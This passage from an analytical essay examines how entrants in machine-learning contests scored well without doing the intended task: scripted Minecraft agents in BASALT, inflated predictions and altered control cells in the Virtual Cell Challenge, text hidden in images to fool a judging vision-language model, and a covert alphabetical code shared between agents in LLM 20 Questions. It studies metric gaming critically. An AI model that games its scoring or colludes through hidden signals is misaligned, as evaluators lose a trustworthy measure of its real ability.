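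| | Cloned | Engineered | Hybrid | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 20.30 ± 1.81 | 24.21 ± 1.46 | 25.49 ± 1.40 | 32.56 ± 1.85 |
| Cave | 24.32 ± 1.27 | 24.29 ± 1.21 | 25.14 ± 1.19 | 32.90 ± 1.52 |
| Waterfall | 15.16 ± 2.10 | 23.16 ± 1.60 | 26.53 ± 1.39 | 24.39 ± 1.62 |
| Pen | 21.87 ± 1.94 | 23.56 ± 1.38 | 26.49 ± 1.48 | 33.89 ± 1.73 |
| House | 19.83 ± 1.92 | 25.81 ± 1.66 | 23.81 ± 1.55 | 39.05 ± 2.53 |

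Overall, learned navigation added 1.28 points, less than the combined uncertainty of about 2. It seems to have helped most on the waterfall and pen tasks, where finding the right place matters, but on the house task the engineered version rated higher. The cloned agent trailed both versions with hand-written routines by a larger margin. On the waterfall task, the engineered version led it by 8 points.

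The engineered version did without the human demonstrations but kept the classifier, and so still relied on the other source of human data, the 81,888 labels. The state machine depended on the classifier to determine where the agent was, so the labels may well have contributed more than the demonstrations did. Measuring that would have required a version with no labels.

### The 2022 contest

For the second contest, the organisers narrowed the theme to fine-tuning, or training an existing model further for a particular purpose. Entrants could start from VPT, an OpenAI model that had learned to play Minecraft by imitating people in internet videos and could already walk around and explore. The organisers also released far more recordings of people doing the tasks, and fine-tuned VPT on them by behavioural cloning to make a new baseline.

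Participation rose from 37 teams to 63. The organisers replaced the small group of contractors with 65 workers from Amazon's crowdsourcing site, who had to pass a Minecraft quiz and justify every choice in writing. After discarding 417 poor answers, the organisers had 3,049 comparisons, of which 28% to 44% were draws, depending on the task. The change of judges may explain part of the drop from 80%.

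| Entry | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoUp (1st) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (2nd) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| voggite (3rd) | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 | 0.06 |
| KAIROS (9th) | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| KABasalt (11th) | −0.57 | −0.23 | −0.41 | −0.31 | −0.38 |
| Cloning baseline | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
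| Human 1 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| Human 2 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |

The text of Milani and colleagues' retrospective gives GoUp an overall score of 2.09, but its four task scores average 0.73 and add up to 2.91. The later paper on the contest data also gives 0.73. Scores from 2021 and 2022 are not comparable because each year had its own pool of agents.

GoUp noticed that in every task the agent walks around, finds a target and then does something there. For walking, it used VPT, fine-tuned on recordings of people looking for caves. To find targets, it trained image detectors on roughly 26,000 labelled pictures of caves and holes, flat ground, animals and mountain tops. The agent's actions at the target were mostly scripted.

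To build a house, the script first checked that the ground was flat by making the agent take a few actions and measuring how the picture changed. It then dug or placed blocks where necessary. If that failed, the agent looked for another site. Once the ground was flat, the script ran fixed sequences of commands for the pillars, walls and door. While building, it kept the agent facing the right way by detecting straight lines in the picture.

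The waterfall and house tasks supplied 0.58 of GoUp's 0.73 points. On the cave task, which involves no building, UniTeam did better.

UniTeam did no further training. Its agent searched the recordings for a moment that resembled its current situation and copied what the person had done next. It searched again when the two situations became too different, or after 128 steps at the latest. Voggite improved on the cloning baseline by giving more weight to rare but important actions, such as pouring out the water. The team also hand-coded some changes in the agent's behaviour after those actions.

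Besides choosing the better attempt, the judges had answered more specific questions about each pair of videos, and Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues analysed the answers in *BEDD*. GoUp created waterfalls at a rate closer to that of the human players, but it did poorly on everything else, including the choice of location and the quality of the picture. Those parts depended on taste rather than on anything a programmer could specify in a script, and they were the reason the organisers had chosen the task. GoUp still won it comfortably, probably because most of its rivals rarely made a waterfall at all.

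### Two attempts to learn from preferences

KAIROS, the 2021 winner, took a very different approach in 2022. While its agent trained, people compared videos of its attempts, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. The agent learned from both the predicted rewards and the demonstrations, using a method based on IQ-Learn.

KABasalt also aimed to train a reward model on preferences. Its main contribution was connecting VPT to standard software for reinforcement learning and imitation, which took a lot of work because the interfaces were incompatible.

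KAIROS scored −0.36 and KABasalt −0.38, both slightly below the baseline's −0.32. Gaps this small may be noise, especially since KAIROS was ahead of the baseline on caves and houses but behind it on waterfalls and pens. A later comparison in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also found no difference. KAIROS's entry and a cloned agent based on VPT each found a cave in 27% of attempts, and neither completed any of the other tasks.

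Even a clear gap between KAIROS and the baseline would not have isolated the effect of the human choices, because the two also used different training methods. Isolating that effect would have required comparing KAIROS's own system with and without the human feedback.

### What counts as human feedback

The organisers judged both contests successful. They wrote that participants in the first had found several different solutions that significantly improved on the baseline. They believed that the second had achieved its main research goals of encouraging new algorithms for tasks that are hard to specify.

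This verdict fits how the organisers had defined the subject from the start. CHAI's *NeurIPS MineRL BASALT Competition Launches* (2021), an announcement from the research centre where several organisers worked, says that people must communicate the goal "through demonstrations, preferences, or some other form of human feedback". VentureBeat's *BASALT Minecraft competition aims to advance reinforcement learning* quotes Rohin Shah, who led the project, as hoping that both people working on imitation learning and people working on comparisons would use BASALT.

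On this definition, obsidian's result is the best evidence for the intended technique. It learned from demonstrations, used little knowledge of the game, and scored 0.61, compared with −0.21 for simple cloning. All the prize winners in both years used human recordings, and KAIROS and GoUp also used human labels.

Almost any entry satisfies such a broad definition. The organisers gave everyone demonstrations, and the baseline is itself an example of learning from human feedback. The winner was therefore almost certain to have used some human data, and that alone does not show that the data was why it won. In GoUp's case, the scores suggest that the building scripts mattered more.

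If the definition covers only learning from people's judgements of the agent's behaviour, the contests provide very little evidence. Three prize winners tried this, but NotYourRL replaced the human judgements with automatic ones, and the other two finished near the baseline. These results are weak evidence against preference learning, because the conditions made it hard to use. Goecks and colleagues considered reinforcement learning infeasible without a reward and with so little computing time. Shah and colleagues add that, without a reward, teams could not easily tell whether a change had helped. The 2021 public leaderboard didn't solve this problem, because it had too few comparisons and its ranking was completely different from the final one. All but about five teams that year only modified or extended the baseline's cloning code.

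Teams that need results within a few months will choose whatever gives the quickest progress, which under these limits was imitation and scripting. They might have chosen differently with more computing power and working code for learning from comparisons.

### Whether a script is feedback too

The proposal's broad definition of feedback includes programmed reward functions. Taken literally, the definition also covers scripts, because a programmer who writes a routine for building a house is telling the agent what a house should look like, in more detail than any choice between two videos could. KAIROS's building routines also repeated actions from the human recordings.

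But the proposal also says the goal was to promote learning from human feedback "rather than reward functions", so the organisers did not want to promote every type of feedback. A system that follows a script learns nothing from it, and someone has to foresee every situation in which the script will run.

The interface rule, which required that anyone fluent in English could provide the feedback after reading a few pages, suggests a practical way to separate feedback from other human input. Such a person can say which of two waterfalls looks better, or whether a picture contains a cave, but cannot write GoUp's house-building routine. If the organisers had applied this standard to all human input, the image labels of KAIROS and GoUp would have counted as feedback, but the state machines and building scripts would not.

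The rule applied only to feedback given during training. The organisers intended it to let contractors repeat the process, not to serve as a definition. Entrants who prepared their human input beforehand, as code or labels, did not have to meet it. Live feedback therefore required work that a script did not: building an interface, writing instructions and coping with network delays.

### Prizes for following the intent

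The organisers had hoped that averaging over four tasks would favour general methods over hard-coding for each one. KAIROS still won because of its performance on one task, and GoUp still wrote separate scripts.

Milani and colleagues discuss this tension between the intent of a contest and its score. They had decided against strict rules on method and offered separate prizes for research instead. In 2021, NotYourRL won the $500 prize for creative research, compared with $10,000 for the top three places. In 2022, five advisers could each give $1,000 to a team, while the top three shared $14,000. The advisers read a description of each method, watched a video of the agent, and could also look at its score. They tended to prefer elegant and ambitious ideas, even from teams with low scores. Two chose UniTeam, two chose KABasalt and one chose KAIROS.

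Milani and colleagues cite KAIROS as a team that followed the contest's intent and won a research prize despite a low score. The research prizes rewarded work that ranked low, but the advisers were judging ideas, so a prize was not evidence that a method worked. A team that cared only about the money still had good reason to write a script, since first place paid $7,000.

Milani and colleagues think organisers can adjust the balance between objective scores and subjective interest. They also recommend giving entrants a wider range of example programs, so that teams that want to follow the contest's intent can start from working code.

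### BASALT since the contests

The organisers have made the data available as the BEDD dataset, which contains 13,928 videos of people doing the four tasks, with 26 million pairs of images and actions, and all 3,049 comparisons from the 2022 judging. The videos total 361 hours, although the 2022 retrospective gives a figure of more than 600. Researchers can rate a new agent against 17 existing ones, including the two humans, without repeating all the original comparisons, which took 273 hours of work.

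Milani and colleagues also want researchers to use the comparisons to train reward models, which could give quick estimates of an agent's quality during development. The benchmark still requires human judges for the final evaluation. The contest produced the kind of data that preference learning needs, but only as a by-product of judging the 2022 submissions, so that year's entrants could not use it.

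*Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) attributes the cloned baseline agent's trouble with long plans to its short memory. According to *Zero-shot Imitation Policy via Search in Demonstration Dataset* (2024), VPT's memory covers the last 128 frames. That is about six seconds at 20 frames per second, while the people in the recordings took six and a half minutes on average to build a house. *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Embedded Demonstration Dataset* (Malato, Hautamäki and colleagues, 2023) developed UniTeam's idea further. It found that searching the recordings works about as well as trained models, and that an agent can switch to a new task by searching different recordings.

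The most recent comparison comes from Ryu and colleagues, whose system, Mirror, has two parts. A video model, fine-tuned on the BASALT recordings, generates the next images that a person doing the task would see. A second model predicts which keys and mouse movements would produce those images, which it learns from only five hours of practice in the game. Mirror can therefore learn from videos without a record of which keys people pressed, and it uses neither rewards nor preferences.

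| Share of attempts that succeeded | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror, from video alone | 82% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Mirror, with recorded actions | 91% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| UniTeam | 64% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GoUp | 36% | 36% | 18% | 91% |
| Humans | 95% | 100% | 95% | 100% |

The agents' percentages correspond to 11 attempts per task, so Mirror's lead over GoUp on waterfalls, when Mirror has recorded actions, is a single success. Success rates also don't measure how good the result looked, which the original judges could consider. On caves, learning from demonstrations is now clearly ahead of GoUp and close to human performance. None of the learned methods compared, including four vision-language models, succeeded on pens or houses, whereas GoUp's scripts from 2022 built a house in ten of the 11 attempts.

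## Scores that can rise without the thing they stand for

Scoring by formula is quicker and cheaper than BASALT's human judging, but entrants can study the formula as closely as the task. If they find a way to raise the score without doing the task any better, the contest has a metric gap.

Unlike a leak, a metric gap can let an entrant score well without knowing anything about the answers, by exploiting the way the organisers turn predictions into a score. Suppose a rain-forecasting contest counts only the share of rainy days that an entry predicted. Anyone can get full marks by forecasting rain every day. Fresh test data would not expose the trick, because it would also earn full marks on another year's weather. The organisers have to change the formula, for example by deducting points for false alarms.

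The Virtual Cell Challenge of 2025 is unusually well documented, because entrants argued about its formula in public while the contest was still running.

### Three scores for a simulated cell

The Arc Institute, a biology research organisation in California, wants to build a "virtual cell", a model that predicts how a real cell reacts to a disturbance. Its *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* describes the question behind the contest as whether a model can substitute for a laboratory experiment called Perturb-seq, in which biologists silence chosen genes in a large batch of cells and then measure how active the other genes are in each cell.

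For the contest, the institute silenced 300 genes in human embryonic stem cells and measured about 300,000 cells. Entrants received the results for 150 of the silenced genes. The institute used another 50 to score the leaderboard and the last 100 to decide the prizes, with $100,000 for first place. More than 1,200 teams submitted predictions.

Each prediction covered the activity of about 18,000 genes. Call the average change in all of them, compared with untreated control cells, the effect of silencing a gene. The organisers scored the predictions in three ways:

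| Metric | What it measures | Perfect | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination score | Whether the predicted effect is closer to the true effect of the right silenced gene than to those of the others | 1 | 0.514 |
| Differential expression score | The share of the genes that really changed that the entry also marked as changed | 1 | 0.106 |
| Mean absolute error | The average gap between predicted and measured activity | 0 | 0.027 |

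The baseline predicts the average effect from the training data, whichever test gene was silenced. The baseline values come from *virtual cell challenge*, notes by the entrant lcmchris.

Another entrant, Lapierre, in *The Real Value of the Virtual Cell Challenge*, explains how the organisers combined the metrics. An entry earned 0 on a metric for matching the baseline, 1 for perfection, and a proportional score in between. If $b$ is the baseline and $m$ the entry's result, the first two metrics each contributed

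$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{m-b}{1-b}\right)$$

and the error contributed $\max(0,\ (b-m)/b)$. The final score was the average of the three.

The floor at zero in these formulas turned out to matter because an error far worse than the baseline lowers the final score no more than one slightly worse. Take a hypothetical entry with a discrimination score of 0.80, a differential expression score of 0.30 and an error 37 times the baseline. The first two contribute 0.59 and 0.22, the error contributes 0, and the final score, which is the average of the three, is 0.27. Without the floor, the error would contribute −36 and the final score would be about −11.7.

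According to a message that lcmchris quotes, the organisers chose this floor deliberately. They did not want to penalise a model for doing badly on one metric when it might still be good on the others. They acknowledged that some leading entries did poorly on error, but thought the metric could still separate teams if anyone found a way to do well on it.

Few entries had a lower error than the baseline, which guesses the average. That guess is hard to beat because it predicts large changes only for genes that respond to almost everything. Once an entry did worse than the baseline, its builders could let the error grow without further penalty.

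### Why larger predictions scored better

Entrants could raise the discrimination score by multiplying all their predictions by a large number, because the metric penalizes undershooting but not overshooting. Lapierre shows why with a single measured gene. Suppose silencing gene A raises the measured gene's activity by 1, and silencing gene B raises it by 0.1. An entrant who correctly predicts 1 for A is 0.9 closer to A's true effect than to B's. An entrant who predicts 10 is off by 9, but is 9.9 away from B's effect, so the prediction is still 0.9 closer to A's. An entrant who predicts 0.55 has a much smaller error, yet the prediction is equally far from both effects.

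With more than one gene, enlarging can turn a wrong match into a right one. Suppose that silencing A changes two genes by +3 and −3, silencing B changes both by +0.5, and the entrant's prediction for A is +1 and −1. The contest added up the differences over all the genes to get the distance:

| Prediction multiplied by | Prediction for A | Distance to A's true effect | Distance to B's true effect |
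|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1, −1 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | +3, −3 | 0 | 6 |
| 10 | +10, −10 | 14 | 20 |
| 100 | +100, −100 | 194 | 200 |

The original prediction has both directions right but is too small, so it is closer to B, whose effect is weak, than to A. Multiplying it by 3 makes it perfect. It becomes absurdly large when multiplied by 100, but is still closer to A than to B by 6.

The lead stops changing for a simple reason. Let $p$ be the predicted change in one gene, $y$ a true change and $c$ the multiplier. Once $c|p|$ is larger than $|y|$, the difference between them is

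$$|cp - y| = c|p| - \operatorname{sign}(p)\,y$$

The first term grows with $c$, but it is the same whichever silenced gene the organisers compare the prediction with, so it cannot affect which one is closest. Only the second term can, and it contains the sign of the prediction but not its size. Added up over all the genes that an entry predicts will change, the closest match is the silenced gene with the largest value of

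$$\sum_j \operatorname{sign}(p_j)\,y_j$$

An entrant who enlarges the predictions enough therefore needs to know only which genes go up and which go down. The direction matters most for genes with large true changes.

During the contest, the team that finished third published this analysis and tested it on real data in *Effects of Distance Metrics and Scaling on the Perturbation Discrimination Score* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). They took effects measured in K562, a leukaemia cell line, and used them as predictions for the contest's stem cells. The comparison covered 115 silenced genes and 7,581 measured ones. These predictions scored barely above 0.5, the level of random guessing, under the contest's metric, but nearly 0.8 when the team compared only the directions of the effects. As the team multiplied the predictions by larger and larger numbers, the contest score rose steeply and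 then levelled off.

Giving each prediction the correct overall size did not work as well, and the scores stayed close to 0.5. The team explains this using ordinary straight-line distance, which has the same problem. If silencing a gene hardly affects the cell, its true effect is close to zero. A prediction of length $L$ is therefore about $L$ away from that weak effect. It is closer to the right answer, also of length $L$, only if the angle between the two is below 60°. Predictions across kinds of cell are rarely that accurate, so they usually lie closer to weak effects than to the right answer.

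Liu and colleagues deny that enlarging is "hacking" and call it an inherent property of distances that mix size and direction. Their experiment partly supports them, since the K562 data contained real information about which gene was silent that the original metric had missed. Enlarging also cannot create such information, because an entrant who picks the signs at random scores around 0.5 at any size.

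Multiplying a prediction by 100 raises its score without making it a better description of a cell, which is what defines a metric gap. Liu and colleagues themselves write that larger predictions can artificially inflate the score. Lapierre reports that the winning entry's error was more than 37 times the baseline's and still the lowest in the top ten.

The discrimination score also carried more weight than the organisers may have intended. Its baseline was already 0.514, so a gain of 0.01 was worth 0.021 after rescaling, compared with 0.011 for the differential expression score. The differential expression score also had less room to improve. Lapierre used half of the real cells for each silenced gene to predict the other half, and even this near-perfect prediction scored only about 0.39, because the test for changed genes picked up random fluctuations in genes that were almost inactive.

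### Making every gene look changed

For the differential expression score, the organisers found the changed genes by comparing each entrant's predictions with control cells that the entrant also submitted. An entrant could therefore make genes count as changed by altering the controls.

Some teams submitted their control cells as raw counts and their cells with a silenced gene on a logarithmic scale, so every gene appeared to have changed. When an entry marked too many genes, the scoring program kept only those with the largest apparent change. These were the most active genes, because taking logarithms shrinks large numbers the most. Chu explains in *Virtual Cell Challenge Shenanigans*, an account by a team of students, that this raised scores because very active genes were more likely to count as changed, whichever gene the biologists had silenced. Some genes had changed in about 100 of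 the 150 training examples.

*Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* (gmdbioinformatics, 2025) reported that such transformations sometimes made random data score higher than the best models. The gain probably came from the differential expression score, because random signs do not help with discrimination.

The organisers updated the scoring software to reject entries that mixed the two scales, but Chu found a way round the check. Her method set all the control cells close to zero and gave every silenced gene the same prediction, the average activity of ordinary untreated cells, so every active gene again seemed to have changed. The prediction used no information about what any particular silenced gene does, yet on the training data it scored 0.32 for differential expression, three times the baseline and not far below the 0.39 that real measurements had achieved. It was too late to try the method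 on the leaderboard.

Her team had also found a leak in the same contest. For each test gene, the organisers had stated how many cells they had measured and how many molecules they typically found in each one. Silencing an important gene can kill cells or slow them down, so these figures hinted at how strong the effect was. The team found the training gene with the most similar figures and used its cells as the prediction. This raised the score mostly by identifying genes whose silencing had no effect. A scientist using the model instead of doing the experiment would not have those figures. The organisers can remove the leak by withholding those two columns of data, but the trick with the control cells works on any data until they change the scoring.

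### How the winners won

Some teams near the top of the leaderboard called their models "Leaderboard Hacker" and "Hackathon Champion". The three prize winners used more substantial methods than those names suggest, but they all designed their systems around the score.

BioMap Research, which came first, started from a neural network that it had trained on large collections of single-cell data. It added information from a model of proteins and from published experiments in which other laboratories had silenced genes. The team found that AI alone did not reliably beat simple statistics on differential expression or error, so it also gave the network figures for how often each gene had changed in the training data and how active the gene normally was. Chu exploited the same pattern, but BioMap used it as one part of a model that also made different predictions for different silenced genes. BioMap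 trained the network to optimise the discrimination and differential expression scores directly and gave the error only a small weight.

XLearning Lab, in second place, noticed that the discrimination score carried about twice the weight of the differential expression score and planned its entry around that. It used a fairly simple network that predicted average effects rather than individual cells. Liu and colleagues combined effects measured in other cell types, giving more weight to similar ones, and estimated which genes would change significantly in stem cells. They then multiplied everything by a constant they had chosen by testing on the training data.

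The organisers point out that knowing how the metrics behaved was not enough, because teams still needed real biological signals to reach the top. Chu's trick weakens that argument for differential expression, but the argument still holds for discrimination, where entrants had to predict the right signs for each silenced gene. The winning scores are evidence that the teams could tell the effects of different genes apart, but not that anyone could predict how large those effects would be.

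The contest was an even weaker test of deep learning, though Lapierre believes testing it was the main purpose. He spent most of the contest on elaborate neural networks. A few weeks before the deadline, he tried kernel ridge regression, a standard statistical method, which immediately beat all his networks and finished 38th in the contest.

Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025) describes a similar case. The company, which simulates cells, came 15th with a type of model from 1970 and no pretraining on large cell collections. Most of the model's accuracy came from the data of a few published experiments very similar to the contest's own. Cleaning and aligning that data took weeks. Lapierre suspects, but says he cannot prove, that the large networks were mainly learning the same thing as his regression: genes with similar effects in earlier experiments also have similar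 effects in this one. A direct test would be to retrain one of those networks without the earlier experiments.

### A prize for doing well on seven metrics

By the time the organisers saw that error no longer influenced the leaderboard, they thought it would be unfair to change the scoring drastically. Instead, they added a second first prize, the Generalist Prize, also worth $100,000. It used the three original metrics and four others, most of which measured how well predicted changes correlated with real ones. The organisers ranked the 50 entries with the highest contest scores on each metric and gave the prize to the entry with the best average rank. An entry with a larger error than another now always ranked below it on that metric, even if both did worse than the baseline.

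Altos Labs, a company that studies ageing, won with a model trained on about seven million cells. Simple methods also did well. Turbine's regression was among the best generalists, and Lapierre's came tenth and had the best result on one of the correlations.

The prize was only a partial correction. Only entries that already scored well under the original formula were eligible, and Lapierre calculates that all of the top 50 would have had negative scores without the floor on error. Turbine also noticed that one of the four added metrics gave unexpectedly high scores to entries that predicted averages instead of individual cells.

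Lapierre considers the floor at zero the organisers' biggest mistake. Without it, he argues, entrants would have had to balance bold predictions, which help discrimination, against cautious ones, which keep the error low. That is a good case for penalising error, but removing the floor would have created another problem. If all of the top 50 would have scored below zero, anyone who submitted the baseline would have scored zero and beaten them. Entrants would have adapted, but perhaps by predicting as little as possible. Lowering the floor would not have worked either, because further error would still have gone unpenalised once an entry reached the new floor.

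Liu and colleagues propose two ways to repair the discrimination score. The first compares only directions, so multiplying a prediction has no effect. It is easy to do well on, since a prediction needs only to be better than random in most cases. The second, which is stricter, keeps the distance but rescales every prediction to the size of the true effect before measuring. Neither would test whether a model gets the size right, which the team thinks is acceptable because the measured size depends heavily on laboratory conditions and data processing.

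Turbine says the original metrics were "not nearly as flawed as portrayed" and were a reasonable first attempt, because nobody has settled what a virtual cell is for. Some users need to know which genes change, others need to know by how much, and no single score suits both. Turbine agrees that the metrics should be harder to game, and it would prefer to test models on outcomes that matter in an application, such as whether the cells survive.

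This defence explains why the organisers chose several metrics, but it doesn't justify a score that improves when a prediction becomes a hundred times too large. The organisers concluded that models were not yet consistently beating simple baselines on every metric, and that combinations of deep learning and statistics had done better than neural networks alone.

### The 2026 contest

The second edition changed both the score and the task. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) says that a narrow scoring function had encouraged entrants to optimise "against the metric rather than the biology". The final ranking therefore combined six metrics. The institute silenced genes in six new cell lines, using three for the leaderboard and three for the final test. It released no training data, only untreated cells from each line and a list of genes. Entrants could train on any other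 data and use any method.

Illumina (2026), a maker of gene-sequencing machines, announced on 19 November that its BioInsight AI Lab had won. DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), a Chinese report on the results, gives these scores for the top three of the 805 teams that finished:

| Place | Team | Score | Main resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Illumina | 0.4399 | Its own atlas of silenced genes in over 200 cell lines |
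| 2 | FlowState | 0.3348 | 222 public datasets from 128 studies |
| 3 | X-team (Xaira Therapeutics) | 0.3263 | A large model trained on over 37 million cells, plus earlier experiments |

The next four teams were all within 0.02 of second place, so Illumina's lead was unusually large. One of its team members credited the depth, diversity and quality of the company's data as well as its algorithms. Nobody can tell from the ranking how much the data and the algorithms each contributed, because no other team had that data. FlowState, a team of two independent researchers, used no pretrained model.

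All of the top five began with real measurements of the same silenced genes in other cells and adjusted them to the new cells. This was usually possible because published data on one cell line covered 277 of the 300 test genes, and data on two others covered 298. Even X-team, which had the large model, combined the model's output with earlier experiments and then corrected the result statistically. A scientist studying a new kind of cell could consult those measurements too, so using them was neither a leak nor a metric gap. But it does limit what researchers can learn from the contest about models that are supposed to predict a cell's response from its own state.

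DeepTech reports that the institute's analysis found the models' predictions too similar across cell lines. When biologists silence the same gene in different cell lines, the real responses have a similarity of 0.55, but the responses predicted by the ten leading models on the leaderboard had similarities between 0.77 and 0.89. The models had learned what cells have in common but not what makes each line different. David Burke, an adviser to the institute, said that current models add little to a real measurement from another cell line.

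The wider set of metrics probably made it harder to win with one trick, but some predictions were still exaggerated. On the leaderboard data, silencing a gene typically changed between 22 and 44 others significantly. Illumina's model typically predicted about 500, and X-team's between 122 and 136. A model with so many false alarms still won by a wide margin, which suggests the six metrics still penalised them lightly.

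The ranking was also sensitive to how entrants turned a predicted average into a set of individual cells. The institute found that changing this step could move the score by 0.004 even when the average stayed the same, and third and fourth place were only about 0.002 apart. Some of that difference may be deserved, since real cells vary around the average and a good model should capture how. But a team could also gain places this way without better predicting the effect of any gene.

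Laboratory tests of a newer model show what Turbine's preferred kind of test might look like. *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model from Google DeepMind that was trained to predict how a cell's response differs from the average response. On a measure of changed genes, it recovered 49% of the achievable signal, compared with 33% for the average response. The researchers then used it to search for compounds that would make thyroid cancer cells easier for engineered immune cells to attack, and tested suggested compounds in the laboratory. Multiplying the model's predictions by 100 would not have changed the results of those tests. Some of the compounds worked, though the effect varied between cell lines.

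### When a model is the judge

The scoring formulas in the Virtual Cell Challenge were simple enough to analyse on paper. In other contests, a separate AI model produces the score, and entrants can look for inputs that it scores incorrectly.

Kaggle's 2025 contest Drawing with LLMs asked for programs that turn a written description into a picture made of shapes and lines. One model answered questions about each picture to check that it matched the description, and another rated how attractive it was. According to the entrant who finished fourth, the top two teams hid text in their images, and the third- and fifth-place teams optimised the attractiveness rating directly. Both methods are plausible, but this is a competitor's account of other teams' work, so it calls for some caution.

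Models that answer questions about pictures can usually read text in them. If a picture contains the faint words "a lighthouse by the sea", the model may answer yes when asked whether there is a lighthouse, however poor the drawing. To optimise the attractiveness rating, a program makes many small changes to a picture and keeps those that raise it. The early changes may improve the picture, but later ones tend to add textures and colours that raise the rating and that people would not notice or like.

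The 2024 Kaggle contest LLM 20 Questions was meant to test how well language models reason and understand each other. One agent knew a secret word, and its partner, usually built by someone else, had 20 yes-or-no questions to find it. Some entrants instead agreed on a code. The guesser opened with a set question that meant "do you know the code?" If the partner answered yes, the guesser kept asking whether the secret word came before some other word in alphabetical order, halving the list of possible words each time. Nineteen such questions are enough to search a list of 524,288 words, and a short, ordinary program can answer them.

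The partner was supposed to give truthful replies, so no answer leaked. But two agents that shared the code could succeed without using the meaning of any word. The code was useless with a partner that did not recognise it, so an agent also needed an ordinary strategy, and a high rank could reflect either the code or that strategy.

### Human judges can be misled too

Using human judges instead of a scoring formula removes tricks that depend on arithmetic. A person would not prefer a cell in which every gene is a hundred times too active, or give a drawing credit for a caption too faint to see. But people also judge by signs of an ability, which a system can produce without having the ability itself.

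The Loebner Prize was a contest for programs that could pass for human in typed conversation. In the first contest, in 1991, each program or person kept to a single topic. The winner, Joseph Weintraub's PC Therapist, had "whimsical conversation" as its topic, and five of the ten judges took it for a person, according to Stuart Shieber's *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994). On most topics, an irrelevant reply would have given the program away, but in whimsical conversation it could pass for a joke, so the program did not need to understand what the judge had typed.

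Three of the judges also made the opposite mistake. They took a woman who was answering questions about Shakespeare for a computer, at least one of them because she seemed to know more than a person could. The organisers wanted to measure something like intelligence, but the judges were asked only whether they were talking to a human, so a knowledgeable answer could count against the person who gave it.

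Asking judges for more than one overall verdict makes such mismatches easier to find, as BASALT's narrower questions did with GoUp's waterfalls.

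## Rules about method, what they stop and what they cost

Organisers who expect scripts or borrowed answers can forbid them in advance. The organisers of MineRL Diamond, a contest to find a diamond in Minecraft, tried this from 2019 to 2021. Their rules pushed entrants towards methods that learn, but checking compliance took more work than expected, and they later disqualified the team that came first in 2020. In 2026, OpenAI set tight limits on size and computing time in its Parameter Golf contest but left the method open. It then had to rule repeatedly on unexpected methods while the contest was running.

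### What the Diamond rules banned

The Diamond organisers wanted agents that could learn from recordings of human play and a limited amount of practice. Such a method might also work for robots, whose practice is slow and expensive, but a script written for Minecraft would not.

*NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Guss, Castro and colleagues, 2021) gives examples of what the rules allowed and banned. Entrants could give the agent extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, which works in any game, but not for approaching things that looked like trees. The agent could learn when to switch between skills, but entrants could not write the condition for switching, such as whether the agent had a certain item. They could show the agent several recent frames at once, but could not run a hand-made edge detector on them. They could start from a public network trained on ordinary photographs, but not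 from one trained on Minecraft.

The organisers backed these bans with technical safeguards and manual checks:

| Measure | What it blocks |
|---|---|
| Ban on hand-written behaviour | Scripts, and hybrids of scripting and learning |
| Ban on reward shaping | Leading the agent through the task with extra points |
| Encoded commands and observations (from 2020) | Rules that refer to a particular item or command |
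| Retraining from scratch by the organisers | Agents that had more practice or other help than the rules allowed |
| New worlds and altered graphics or game dynamics for retraining | Agents tuned to particular maps or colours |
| Deleting large files from the submitted code | Networks trained in advance on the contest data |
| Eight million frames of practice, and four days on one graphics processor (six days in 2019) | Winning through computing power |
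| Reading the code | Violations that the other measures miss |

Eight million frames is about 111 hours of play at 20 frames per second. Frames the agent skipped also counted toward the limit, and a faster computer did not give the agent more practice.

### Commands that nobody can read

In the 2019 MineRL competition, entrants could still choose by hand which commands the agent could use, as long as the choice did not depend on the situation. *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020) reports that all of the top nine teams shortened the list, for example by removing commands that expert players almost never used. The organisers had hoped for methods that would work in any game, but these choices relied on knowledge of Minecraft.

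For 2020 they therefore replaced each command with a list of 64 unlabelled numbers, and did the same to the agent's information about its belongings. An encoder network $g$ turned commands into numbers, and a decoder network $f$ turned the agent's numbers back into commands. Guss, Milani and colleagues (2021), in *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions*, give the quantity that the organisers trained the two networks to minimise:

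$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[d(f(g(x)),\,x) + H(g(x),\,Z)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[H(f(z),\,X)\big]$$

Here $X$ is the set of valid commands, $x$ is one of them, and $Z$ contains every list $z$ of 64 numbers between −1 and 1. The function $d$ measures how far a decoded command is from the original, so the first term keeps every command recoverable. $H$ is zero inside the given set and grows outside it, so the second term keeps the encoded commands within range, and the third ensures that any numbers the agent picks decode to a command the game accepts. The rules also provided for a new encoding in the final round, so that a program that relied on particular numbers would stop working.

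Entrants responded by using k-means clustering, a standard method for grouping similar lists of numbers, to sort the encoded commands from the human recordings into perhaps 120 or 150 groups. The agent then chose among the group averages. At least four of the top nine teams in the first round of 2020 did this. The organisers' own example programs did it too, which probably helped the idea spread.

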